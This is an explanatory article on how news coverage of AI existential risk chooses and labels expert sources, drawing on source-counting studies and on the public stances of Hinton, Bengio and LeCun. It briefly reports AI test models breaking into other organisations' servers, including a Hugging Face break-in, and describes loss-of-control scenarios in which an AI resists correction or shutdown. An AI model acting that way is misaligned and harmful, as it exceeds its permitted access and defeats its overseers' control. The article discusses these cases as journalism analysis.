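# Whom journalists quote on AI risk: expert sources, false balance and the choice of voices

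## What is at stake when a journalist chooses whom to quote on AI risk?

For several years, scientists, company executives and politicians have argued publicly over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most people follow that argument through the news. Few readers or reporters can test the claims themselves, so a story depends heavily on its sources (the people and documents the reporter quotes, paraphrases or otherwise relies on). Reporters and editors choose the sources, the order in which they appear and what to call them.

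### One story, taken apart

Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, covered a week of alarm inside the AI industry for the Associated Press, a news agency whose stories many outlets reprint. Veiga begins with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, and thought a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. Veiga then describes disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, mostly about models that had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. After that, Veiga cites Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, mathematicians who warned about intelligent machines in the mid-20th century, and unnamed "experts across computer science, philosophy and other fields". The extinction statement, a one-sentence warning that researchers and executives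 signed in 2023, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report each get a paragraph. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest, appears late in the article, followed by Xi Jinping and finally Donald Trump, who played down the need for his administration to check AI development.

Coxon is the only living person Veiga quotes directly. Veiga paraphrases Amodei, Xi and Trump, and the other direct quotations are from companies, the 2023 statement and the safety report. The story relies heavily on unnamed experts, who describe the routes to catastrophe and later call for better testing. Readers cannot find out what any of them works on. The story names no sceptics and no living scientists employed outside an AI company. Veiga writes that "no one knows" how reasonable the fears are and that there is no consensus on the odds, but no one in the story explains the doubt.

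The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, from May 2023, includes the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its "experts" in the opening sentence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio follow, two of the three "godfathers of AI", as the press calls the winners of the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. The third, Yann LeCun, thought the warnings overblown, and the BBC mentions that he "also works at Meta". Those giving the warning come first and outnumber their critics, but the critics are quoted at greater length, so someone checking the story for balance would get different answers from counting names and counting quoted words. LeCun, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford are all quoted directly, Renieris at the greatest length, while Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, is the only person quoted directly on the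 other side. Two of the three critical quotations were second-hand, LeCun's from a tweet and Narayanan's from an earlier interview. The story ends with Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hoping that people will be reassured.

News outlets can run the same quotation but label the speaker differently. In February 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the news agency AFP that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Business Recorder's headline, *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, described Russell's standing. Fortune (2026) ran the same quotation but added that Russell "should know" about the existential risks, which encourages readers to take his word for it. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that reporters made the same assumption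 in September, that the people making the technology must know best. He cites the linguist Emily Bender's dismay at "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

### What the risk is supposed to be

Veiga sorts the disaster scenarios into two kinds. In misuse, AI makes it easier for people to do harm. For example, criminals or a rogue state might use a model to create and spread a disease that kills most of the world's population. In loss of control, which requires no malicious person, developers train a system that turns out to pursue aims they didn't intend, a failure of what researchers call alignment. The system becomes more capable than the people supervising it, perhaps by improving its own design, and then prevents anyone from correcting it or switching it off.

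People worry about other outcomes besides extinction. The Center for AI Safety's list of scenarios, which the BBC summarised, includes regimes using AI for surveillance and censorship, and humanity becoming dependent on machines. The International AI Safety Report, which drew on more than 100 independent experts, describes early signs in current systems of some capabilities relevant to a loss of control, though not at levels that could enable one. According to Veiga, the report calls the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

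### Four positions and several questions

Warners say publicly that advanced AI poses a serious existential risk. Coxon, Amodei and Russell are all warners, but Coxon blames the companies, while Russell blames the governments that let them carry on.

Sceptics hold that the risk is negligible, unproven or too remote to act on. Narayanan's reason, as the BBC quoted it, was that "current AI is nowhere near capable enough for these risks to materialise". He was describing systems from 2023 or earlier, so a reporter who wants to use the quote now has to ask him again.

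Critics who focus on AI's present harms object that talk of extinction draws attention away from them. In a 2023 tweet reproduced in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), Bender accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, makes the milder claim that existential warnings may act as a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, cites Stilgoe and lists fraud, sexual images of children, political deepfakes and copyright violations as harms the warnings might hide.

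Other people expect large benefits and manageable risks. Sunak spoke in 2023 of AI helping paralysed people to walk and finding new antibiotics. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. Ball says actual drug developers stare into the distance when they hear that prediction.

The people quoted on AI risk do not fit neatly on a scale from alarmed to calm, so a journalist cannot represent their views just by quoting one from each end. Hassabis signed the extinction statement, and as CJR observed at the time, hoping that AI will greatly improve lives is compatible with fearing very bad outcomes. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* treats extinction by a rogue AI as hypothetical but mass death from misuse as a real possibility. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) grants that highly capable AI could pose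 extreme risks but argues that more urgent harms should come first because researchers have limited resources. Hendrycks, who warns about AI risk, told the BBC that work on today's problems can help with many of tomorrow's.

Debates about AI risk cover several questions, including whether AI could kill everyone, how soon, whether through misuse or loss of control, whether discussing extinction crowds out other harms, and what governments should do first. The BBC combined two of these questions when it wrote that many experts think fears of extinction are unrealistic and also a distraction, and then cited Renieris as an example. Renieris had said only that she worried more about risks closer to the present, and someone could agree with her while putting the chance of extinction at one in fifty. A reporter who sets Coxon against Renieris has therefore not yet reported a disagreement about the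 odds of extinction. Critics of climate coverage complained of false balance, the presentation of two positions as evenly supported when the evidence is lopsided. In AI coverage, the two people quoted may be answering different questions.

### Who knows what

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a system it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ball writes that when CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to this incident. Engineers had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet, so the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell concluded instead that OpenAI "did not have proper security measures in place".

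Coxon and Mitchell could both be right, because judging what the break-in means for human survival takes several kinds of expertise. People who build models can explain how training produces a system that looks for ways round an obstacle, and how fast that ability is growing. People who test models for failures can tell whether the break-in was a fluke or part of a pattern. People who have run or studied nuclear plants and high-security biological laboratories can assess whether a company can keep a dangerous technology contained, month after month and under deadline. Getting from one break-in to a probability of extinction takes skill at forecasting rare events, and there are no past instances to count.

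The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer terms for sorting such people. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), they asked whose advice should count when politicians must decide a technical matter before scientists have settled it. Starting with their own field, they noted that a sociologist who sets out to study physicists has no expertise in physics. With enough time among physicists, the sociologist may acquire interactional expertise, which is enough to talk with them interestingly and analyse what they do. Contributory expertise is enough to contribute to the physics. A review of the pair's later book in American Scientist (2008) gave their definition of contributory expertise as enough skill and tacit knowledge "to participate fully in an activity".

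People without scientific degrees can have relevant expertise. After fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the fells of Cumbria, in north-west England, local farmers understood their sheep and how rainwater moved over the land, which was directly relevant to deciding what to do. Drawing on a study by Brian Wynne, Collins and Evans argue that the farmers had contributory expertise that in some respects exceeded that of the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice.

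Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, clearly has contributory expertise in AI because the job involves doing alignment research. A reporter who has covered the laboratories for years, and can question Hubinger closely about an experiment without being able to run one, has interactional expertise. Neither kind transfers easily to other fields. Collins and Evans say that scientists have "nothing special to offer" on technical decisions outside their own specialism, which applies to physicists whether they warn about AI or dismiss the warnings. They also describe "referred expertise", which lets someone who has done real research in one science manage a project in a related one better than someone who has never done any. The head of an AI company who used to be a researcher might qualify.

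Hubinger's most widely reported remark, an estimate that AI has a greater than 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade, fell outside Hubinger's specialism. Ball complains that no one seemed curious how Hubinger arrived at it. The complaint is fair, since being skilled at alignment experiments does not make someone skilled at forecasting. But anyone who calls extinction a fantasy is also giving a probability, one close to zero, and should explain it too. It also matters to whom a reporter attributes an estimate. Veiga attributes one of 10 per cent to Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for four months, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

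No one is an expert in all of this, because contributory expertise comes from years of doing one kind of work, and someone who spends those years training models does not spend them running a reactor or scoring forecasts. Most people also lack access to some of the facts. Axios points out that the big laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and have early data on future ones months ahead, so their staff often warn about progress that outsiders cannot see. Ball replies that Coxon's answer to CNN involved no inside knowledge. Both can be right, since insiders do see more but may not draw on it for every claim. A reporter can ask whether a particular claim does.

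Some institutions pool specialists from different fields. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project veterans in 1945, has a board with specialists in each threat it covers. The board sets the Doomsday Clock, a yearly assessment of how near humanity is to a man-made catastrophe. The magazine's editor, John Mecklin, told CJR in 2023 that scientists and policy experts still differed widely on whether machine superintelligence would ever arrive. A reporter who quotes four people in a news story has to assemble a small version of such a board in a hurry. Collins and Evans would say that this takes interactional expertise in every field involved, plus a knack for translation. They associate that knack with journalists, teachers and novelists, and admit they cannot explain it.

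### What to ask about a source

Collins and Evans list several ways that people who cannot follow the science can still judge a claim. They can ask whether the person making it has the right experience, whether that person has made unreliable claims before, whether the claim is consistent, and whether it is so self-serving as to cause concern. A reporter quoting someone on AI risk can reduce these questions to what the person knows, what they stand to gain and how typical their view is.

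How well placed a source is to know something can change from one sentence to the next. Amodei is a strong source on what Anthropic's unreleased models can do and a weaker one on when a swarm of agents might seize the internet. A source's confidence is little help in judging this. Collins and Evans found that the scientists most certain about a dispute are usually one step removed from it and learn of it in condensed form. Their evidence came from fields like gravitational-wave physics, so the finding may not apply to the AI warnings of September 2026, which came from inside the laboratories.

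The executives are the obvious example of sources with something to gain, because they sell the technology they warn about. Axios notes that critics see their warnings as hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing". LeCun worked for Meta when he called the warnings overblown, and professors and columnists have reputations at stake too. An interest does not make a claim false or even insincere. Ball, for example, has no patience with the warnings but believes that Coxon and Hubinger meant them.

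How typical a view is can be the hardest thing for readers to judge, because a person quoted alone tends to look like a representative of some group. Some sources also speak for the whole profession. LeCun tweeted that AI researchers' most common reaction to "these prophecies of doom is face palming". Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. A reporter could check either claim only by finding out how many of their colleagues hold the view attributed to them.

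## Who is quoted in news about AI?

Since 2018, researchers have counted the people who appear in AI news in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. People from companies usually appear more often than academics, and a few famous people appear far more often than anyone else. The counts cover AI news in general, much of it about products and investment, and the most recent one ends in April 2024.

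### Companies and universities

In one of the early counts, *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen and Nielsen of the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, examined eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British outlets. Industry supplied 33 per cent of the unique sources and academics 17 per cent, according to the institute's follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019). The subject matter probably explains much of the gap. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the institute's announcement of the first study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the company.

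The figure for the New York Times is higher. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined a sample of the newspaper's AI articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67 per cent of the people quoted worked in the commercial tech industry. Civil society organisations accounted for only 3.5 per cent of the people mentioned. This doesn't mean that industry's share doubled in six years, because Barakat studied only one American newspaper for three months. She also does not say how many articles or people the sample contained, so a few articles that quoted many people could have changed the result considerably. Some company people were also in the news as parties to a dispute. For example, one article covered a judge's dismissal of a lawsuit that X, Elon Musk's social network, had brought against a group that researches online hate.

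Barakat also looked at how the newspaper described people. Several articles called people from the tech industry "AI experts", while another called a professor at Berkeley an "outside expert". The word "outside" suggests that the real experts work at the companies. In another article, "civil society groups and academics" warned about lost jobs and disinformation, but the reporter named none of them. Barakat gives examples of these habits but doesn't count them, so it is hard to know how common they were.

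The most careful count is a German study, *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026). It covers 905 articles about ChatGPT and similar tools that ten newspapers and magazines published between November 2022 and April 2024. Software picked out the names, and a coder then checked everyone the articles quoted, directly or indirectly. The articles quoted someone about language models on 1,247 occasions. People from companies accounted for 30.1 per cent of these, scientists for 29.8 per cent and politicians for 12 per cent.

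The tie depends, however, on how scientists who work in industry are classified. Lüders and colleagues counted 54 cases in which the scientists did their research for organisations with a stake in AI, such as Google DeepMind. When these were moved to the industry category, industry led by 34.4 per cent to 25.5 per cent, though the researchers couldn't confirm that all 54 worked for profit-making firms. Someone like Anthropic's Evan Hubinger could be counted in either group, so a newspaper could considerably shift its apparent balance by changing how it describes such people.

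Lüders and colleagues also sorted the speakers by what they knew, building on Collins and Evans's idea of contributory expertise. About 41 per cent of the experts had practical skill in building AI applications, 25 per cent could assess the technology's consequences, and 20 per cent had scientific knowledge of how it works. Lüders and colleagues conclude that the coverage had too few independent assessments from people with scientific knowledge. But they often inferred practical skill from a person's employer, so the 41 per cent is partly a count of who works at software companies. In their worked example, Sam Altman counts as an expert in developing language models because he runs OpenAI, although the remark being coded was a tweet calling ChatGPT "incredibly limited", which any user could have said. The two coders also agreed on this measure less often than researchers normally want, so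 Lüders and colleagues treat it as tentative.

An older American study raises another difficulty, which is deciding whom to compare with business sources. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) examined 399 newspaper articles. According to Lüders and colleagues, 65 per cent of the articles had a source from business, 29 per cent had a researcher, and 24 per cent had an expert from outside the sciences, such as a scholar of ethics. Lüders and colleagues add the two kinds of expert together to get something close to a balance with business, but the sum may count some articles twice, since one article can quote both a computer scientist and an ethicist.

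News about AI quotes people from companies unusually often for a scientific subject. Lüders and colleagues list studies of news about cloning, stem cells and infectious diseases in which scientists were the largest group of sources. They suggest that business people become more prominent once a technology looks likely to make or lose money, as happened in coverage of carbon capture. Journalists may also quote companies because much of the relevant knowledge is there. A reporter who wants to know how a chatbot works has good reason to ask the people who built it, and we can't tell from counts of sources whether journalists quote companies for that reason or out of deference.

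### How concentrated the coverage is

In the 2019 study, the Reuters Institute asked which academics reporters turn to. It used Google Scholar, a search engine that tracks citations between researchers, to list the 150 most cited AI specialists with academic email addresses in Britain and another 150 in the United States. It then searched for their names, together with AI-related words, in 34 British and 80 American news outlets from 1980 to September 2019.

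In Britain, ten of the 150 scholars received 76.9 per cent of all the mentions. If reporters had spread their attention evenly, those ten would have received 6.7 per cent. On average, each of them had about 47 times as many mentions as each of the other 140. In the United States, the top ten received 70 per cent, or about 33 times as many per scholar as the rest. More than half the scholars in each country had no mentions, although their work accounted for more than half of the citations.

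The academics mentioned most in the news were mostly not the most cited ones. Britain's ten most cited scholars had 27.4 per cent of the citations but 7.5 per cent of the mentions, about what ten scholars picked at random would get. The American ten had only 3.6 per cent of the mentions. Later writers sometimes confuse the most cited with the most mentioned. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reports that the ten most cited scholars took up 70 per cent of the media space, but that figure is for the ten most mentioned. The institute found no significant relation between citations and mentions in its statistical model. Everyone on the lists was already near the top of the field, so this shows only that academic standing made no detectable difference among leading scholars, not that reporters ignore it.

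A tie to industry made much more difference. Scholars who had one made up 16 per cent of the two lists but received 64.8 per cent of the mentions. On average, they were mentioned roughly eight times as often as colleagues without one in Britain, and eleven times as often in the United States. The institute's model, which also allowed for citations, field, gender and length of career, produced ratios of about 35 and 21, but these are so uncertain that the simple averages are a safer guide. The institute adds that cause and effect may run the other way, since companies like to hire already well-known academics.

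These studies counted names, and an article can name someone who said nothing to the reporter. The lists also left out campaigners, officials and company researchers with no university address. The search ended three years before ChatGPT was released, when AI was in the news much less.

The German figures at first suggest that things have changed. Lüders and colleagues found about 860 people talking about language models, and 83 per cent of them appeared only once. Musk came up 33 times and Altman 32, together about 5 per cent of the total. The researchers describe the result as dispersed.

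Some of the contrast between the British and German results comes from the method. The Reuters Institute started from a list of scholars, including those whom no one had mentioned, while Lüders and colleagues started from the people who appeared in newspapers. Without the scholars who had no mentions, about 57 remain on the British list, and the top ten, or 17 per cent, received 77 per cent of the mentions. In Germany, the 17 per cent of people who appeared more than once accounted for about 43 per cent of the appearances. German coverage was therefore less concentrated even on a comparable basis, but not nearly as evenly spread as it seems from the 83 per cent of people who appeared only once. The German data also cover 17 months rather than 39 years, which gave regular sources less time to accumulate appearances. They include teachers, novelists and others whom a reporter might call once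 about how they use a chatbot.

Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, in *Entraîner l’actualité* (2023), used software to find the people named in 7,244 articles about AI from four Canadian newspapers and a magazine between 2012 and 2021, and interviewed 14 journalists. Among specialists, computer scientists who work on AI appeared most often. Geoffrey Hinton appeared more in the English-language press and Yoshua Bengio more in the French, and both had built their careers in Canada. No researcher who studies AI critically appeared more than 40 times in the ten years, or in more than about one article in 180. Nearly 45 per cent of the French-language articles ran in the business pages, where reporters had less reason to look for a critic. One journalist said that the press presents new technologies in a very "wow" way 90 per cent of the time.

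Most of the experts quoted are men, mainly because most people in the field are men. Women made up 18 of the 300 scholars on the Reuters Institute's lists, or 6 per cent, and received 6.7 per cent of the mentions. The share differed between the two countries, at 1.4 per cent for the ten British women and 11.4 per cent for the eight American women, but one or two well-known people can decide the result when the numbers are this small. *Analyzing Womens Representation and Gender Bias in AI Media Coverage* (2025) cites a more recent finding that men are over 75 per cent of the experts quoted in major newswire articles.

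### Why reporters go back to the same people

The journalists the Reuters Institute interviewed for the 2019 study mostly blamed a lack of time. A new source takes effort to find and may be dull or may not ring back before the deadline. One British technology journalist admitted that reporters, particularly in broadcasting, find somebody with "a plausible manner" and stick with that person for too long. Traffic targets also encouraged reporters at tabloids and online outlets to return to topics that had attracted readers before.

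The same patterns appear in news about other subjects. The sociologist Herbert Gans observed journalists at two American television networks and two news magazines for *Deciding What's News* (1979). He found that they preferred sources who had been useful before, could easily supply what the story needed, were articulate and held positions of authority. A scholar can meet all these criteria without being the best person to ask. The Reuters Institute similarly says that people who are quoted regularly are experts both in their subject and in being a source.

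Press offices save reporters even more time. Leon Sigal's *Reporters and Officials* (1973) found that most front-page news in the New York Times and the Washington Post came through routine channels such as press releases, briefings and official proceedings, which made government officials the main sources. In AI news, companies have taken over much of that role. One of the British journalists estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned artificial intelligence. Some interviewees strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. Universities have press offices too, but many can't match what a large technology company spends.

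Some reporters also take quotations from each other. A British tabloid journalist told the institute that this was "bridging the line with stealing", and that the trick was to rewrite the material in your own way. The BBC's second-hand quotations from LeCun and Narayanan were more respectable. A single conversation with a reporter can therefore put a researcher in a dozen articles, and a count of mentions will make it look as if a dozen journalists had each chosen to consult that researcher.

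The reporters who cover AI are a small group. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study by Nguyen and Hekman of 3,098 articles from four British and American outlets over 11 years, in which one journalist, Cade Metz, had written more than 200, or about one in fifteen. When one reporter writes that much of the coverage, his contacts strongly affect who becomes known as an AI expert.

Companies have also hired many of the people reporters might have called for an independent view. One British journalist complained that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind". This was an exaggeration, but some academics had taken leave from their universities to work in industry, and others split their time between the two. A reporter who calls a professor for an outside opinion may not know that the professor also works for a company.

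### Who sets the terms

Being quoted first can matter more than being quoted often, as Stuart Hall and colleagues argued in *Policing the Crisis* (1978), a study of how British newspapers covered mugging. Reporters who are short of time and want authoritative statements go to powerful institutions at the start of a story. Hall called these institutions primary definers because everyone else has to respond to their account of what happened. Critics who are quoted later have to argue within that account or risk seeming off the subject.

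When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, it was the first to say what its own system had done. Coxon and Mitchell then drew different lessons from the incident. AI companies will likely often be the first to describe such incidents, since they hold the records of their own tests.

Hall's theory works less well where the powerful disagree among themselves. The media scholar Philip Schlesinger objected that it gave too little weight to how official sources compete to define an issue. AI companies compete in this way. In 2023, Meta's LeCun disagreed with the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind about the risk of extinction, so it would be hard to say that the industry had imposed a single view of it on the press.

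In a 1990 article on the New York Times's coverage of American policy in Nicaragua, W. Lance Bennett argued that journalists match the range of views in the news to the range of views among officials, a pattern he called indexing. The newspaper gave more room to opposition of every kind when members of Congress opposed the president, and less when they went quiet. On this theory, journalists quote an outsider with a good argument mainly when someone in power is already saying something similar.

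It's unclear how well indexing fits AI. In Germany, politicians were only 12 per cent of the people quoted on language models, and Lüders and colleagues contrast this with Covid-19 and climate change, where politicians played a much larger part. Politicians who are rarely quoted can do little to set the limits of coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues compared 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch, and found that the language became more centred on experts and political leaders. That would make indexing more likely.

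The theory seems more promising if company heads and famous scientists take the place of officials. In March 2023 an open letter signed by Bengio and others called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Until then, most of the people talking about language models in the German newspapers had been affected by them but had no special knowledge. In April people with practical expertise rose to 35 per cent of the speakers, and people who could assess the consequences rose to 18 per cent, slightly ahead of those who were merely affected. Lüders and colleagues think the letter may have caused this, but the change soon faded. People who could assess the consequences became more prominent again between July and September, though the researchers knew of no event that would explain it. One month's figures from ten newspapers are weak evidence for any theory, and they record who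 was speaking but not whether the range of opinions had widened.

### Stories about extinction

No study appears to have counted the people quoted in news stories about existential risk from AI. Researchers were slow to study news coverage of AI risks, and *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) criticized earlier work on AI news for not engaging with them. Since then, the larger studies have tended to use software that examines an article's wording or message but not who is speaking.

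*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to extract the moral of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely than those from the other regions to carry a moral about caution. Most of that gap arose because the North American press was more negative in general. Its articles on other subjects were even more negative than those on AI, and adjusting for general tone reduced the gap to 5 points.

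Barakat's figures for the New York Times come from the same period, so it seems that American newspapers can quote mostly company people and still publish plenty of cautionary stories. Industry sources may not make for cheerful coverage of extinction, even if the British study of 2018 might suggest that they do for AI in general. The 67 per cent figure may not apply to extinction either, because those stories usually start from a resignation, an open letter or an alarming test result, and a reporter covering one of those will call different people from a reporter covering a new phone. Industry's share could be smaller, or it could be larger if most of the warnings come from the companies or from people who have just left them, like Coxon, whom Veiga quoted.

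Anyone counting sources also has to decide what counts as an appearance. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) ran with a photograph of Hinton, described in the caption as "Godfather of AI". The warning that "most people could die" came from Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei in 2016 and was about to join OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. A search for names, like the Reuters Institute's, would count a mention for both men.

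## Why are the "godfathers of AI" the default experts?

Semafor ran Geoffrey Hinton's photograph with Paul Christiano's warning, presumably because more readers would recognise Hinton. The Guardian interviewed Hinton twice in three weeks that autumn. After the second interview, *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026) reported his view that humans might turn out to have been better off never developing AI. The Greek news site iefimerida (2026) repeated the remark the next day, and the Chinese portal Sina (2026) covered the interview two days after that. Editors in all three countries called him a godfather of AI.

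### How three men came to share a nickname

The nickname originally belonged to Hinton alone and covered only deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simulated neurons on large amounts of data. Hinton credits Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his online courses, with using it first. Ng was happy to accept the credit but seems to have heard this from Hinton, so the story depends on Hinton's memory. The University of Toronto, where Hinton is an emeritus professor, reported that he told the Daily Telegraph he felt "slightly embarrassed" by the name. The university later published an interview with him as *The Godfather in Conversation*.

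In March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, gave its 2018 Turing Award to Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Its announcement, reposted by the German research centre DFKI (2019), called them "Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution". Bloomberg's headline was *Three ‘Godfathers of Deep Learning’ Selected for Turing Award*. A Canadian business channel changed this to *Canadian artificial intelligence 'godfathers' win Turing Award* (2019), which extended the label from deep learning to all of AI and wrongly implied that LeCun, who is French, was Canadian. The Verge, in a story reposted by ICT.az (2019), wrote that people sometimes called the three men the "godfathers of AI". The phrase was therefore already in use, and it is unclear who first applied it to all three, but the award settled which researchers it referred to.

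Coverage of the prize was cheerful. LeCun told Fortune (2019) that he expected breakthroughs in medical imaging, self-driving cars and lawnmowers that trim only weeds. "It's not like we have a monopoly on good ideas," he added. He meant that companies would find uses for the technology he had never imagined, but his remark is also a good reason for journalists not to ask the same three people about everything.

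In May 2023 Hinton told the New York Times that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. A godfather of the technology turning against it made a much better story than a prize. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024. In a telephone interview for the Nobel Prize's website, *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he said he hoped it would make him "more credible" when he argued that language models really understand what they are saying, which linguists of Noam Chomsky's school deny. A physics prize is an odd qualification for that dispute. Hinton himself said in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), recorded that December, that he doesn't do physics and is really a psychologist trying to understand the brain. Headlines have less room for such details. In Brazil, *Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel e "pai" da IA* (Martins, 2026) introduced him as a Nobel winner and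 the "father" of AI.

### Where they stand in late 2026

Hinton, now 78, wants AI development to slow down. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Kennedy (2026) asked him whether AI might exterminate mankind. Hinton replied that there was "a significant chance of that", though people could still do a lot to prevent it. He was glad that Anthropic warns about the dangers, but doubted its argument for continuing development in case China gets there first.

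Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build trustworthy AI, which has CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to an AFP report in The Korea Times (2026). He told AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI, and told CBS News in November that "we're racing towards huge dangers". In October he published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), to researchers who had trained with him or on his work. Frontier companies build the most capable models.

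LeCun left Meta to start AMI Labs, which is building "world models", systems meant to predict how their surroundings will behave. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he thinks large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a dead end. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he blames the Hugging Face break-in on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test their models, and calls Dario Amodei "deluded". In Seoul that month, according to Park (2026) of the Korean site iNews24, LeCun said an AI takeover of the world was science fiction. He argued that today's systems aren't clever enough to control humanity, and that AI improves gradually in many separate areas, so nothing superhuman can appear suddenly.

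Bengio and LeCun each run an organisation that would benefit if people believed him. Governments fund Bengio's LawZero because they take the risk seriously. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun was raising $1 billion for AMI in June, and investors have more reason to back him if they share his doubts about language models. But both men held their views before they had these interests. Bengio signed the letter calling for a pause two years before he founded LawZero, and LeCun was dismissing the warnings while he worked at Meta, which was building large language models itself.

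### Visible scientists

Rae Goodell described this kind of fame in *The Visible Scientists* (1977), a study of a small group of American scientists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the anthropologist Margaret Mead, whom the press sought out on matters beyond their own research. Goodell found that they tended to work on topical subjects, enjoy controversy, speak plainly, and have a colourful image and a solid scientific reputation. The reputation reassures editors, and the other traits make a story more interesting to readers.

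Hinton has all five. In October he told the Guardian that people were creating "alien beings", and he called Donald Trump "a corrupt, senile felon" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). When Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's estimate of the risk had no scientific basis, Hinton answered that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The answer is memorable, but it assumes the figure that Huang was disputing.

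A reporter can justify quoting a prizewinner with the two words "Nobel laureate", but needs a paragraph to explain why someone's experiments on a model's behaviour are relevant. Kennedy makes the reasoning explicit when she asks why anyone wouldn't listen to a man who has devoted his life to understanding how AI works.

Hinton's regret also gives reporters a way into a difficult subject. Joshua Rothman profiled him for the New Yorker in 2023 under the headline "Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built". Rothman told Chip Scanlan of Nieman Storyboard, a site about narrative journalism, that AI's history covers philosophy, business and science fiction over a century or more. He said it would be crazy to try to fit all that into one piece, but writing about Hinton "would get you into the ballpark".

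The three also disagree with each other. Forlini begins her interview by observing that LeCun is the only one of them who isn't deeply concerned. A reporter who quotes LeCun against Hinton doesn't have to decide whether the dissenter is qualified, because both men have won the same award.

### From building AI to predicting extinction

The best argument for listening to the godfathers is that the risk of losing control of AI depends partly on how learning systems generalise, meaning how they behave in situations their training did not cover. All three have worked on this for decades. Hinton explains that programmers write the procedure by which a network learns, but the network then extracts its own structure from the data, so nobody knows exactly how the finished system works. This is well within his field, and it is a good reason to doubt claims that developers can simply program an AI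 to obey.

They were also right about neural networks when most of their colleagues thought the idea hopeless. Hinton compares those colleagues to the geologists who once rejected continental drift, but he adds that most ideas that contradict accepted opinion turn out to be wrong. LeCun has the same history of defying his field, and is doing so again by dismissing large language models.

Two of the three changed their minds, which should make their warnings more credible, because people do not usually talk themselves into believing that their life's work is dangerous. Bengio writes that he used to minimise his colleagues' arguments because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm, and that ChatGPT made that impossible. Hinton wishes that he had worried sooner. He gave up a job at Google over the change, though he was 75 and had already had a long career, and both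 men lost some goodwill among old colleagues.

But Hinton and Bengio had the same expertise when they won the Turing Award, and at that time they thought the danger was remote. Knowing how to build neural networks was evidently compatible with either view. They changed their minds because of new evidence, mainly how capable the new chatbots were, so a reporter who quotes them on the change should also explain what persuaded them.

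The prizes reward building things, and even the credit for that is imprecise. Hinton has said that backpropagation, the method by which most neural networks learn from their errors, was mainly David Rumelhart's idea and that other people had found it earlier. He also thinks that his collaborator Terry Sejnowski could easily have shared the Nobel. A prize also guarantees little outside the work that earned it. After winning the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, Linus Pauling warned, with good reason, about radioactive fallout from nuclear tests, but he later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for colds and cancer, a claim that did not hold up.

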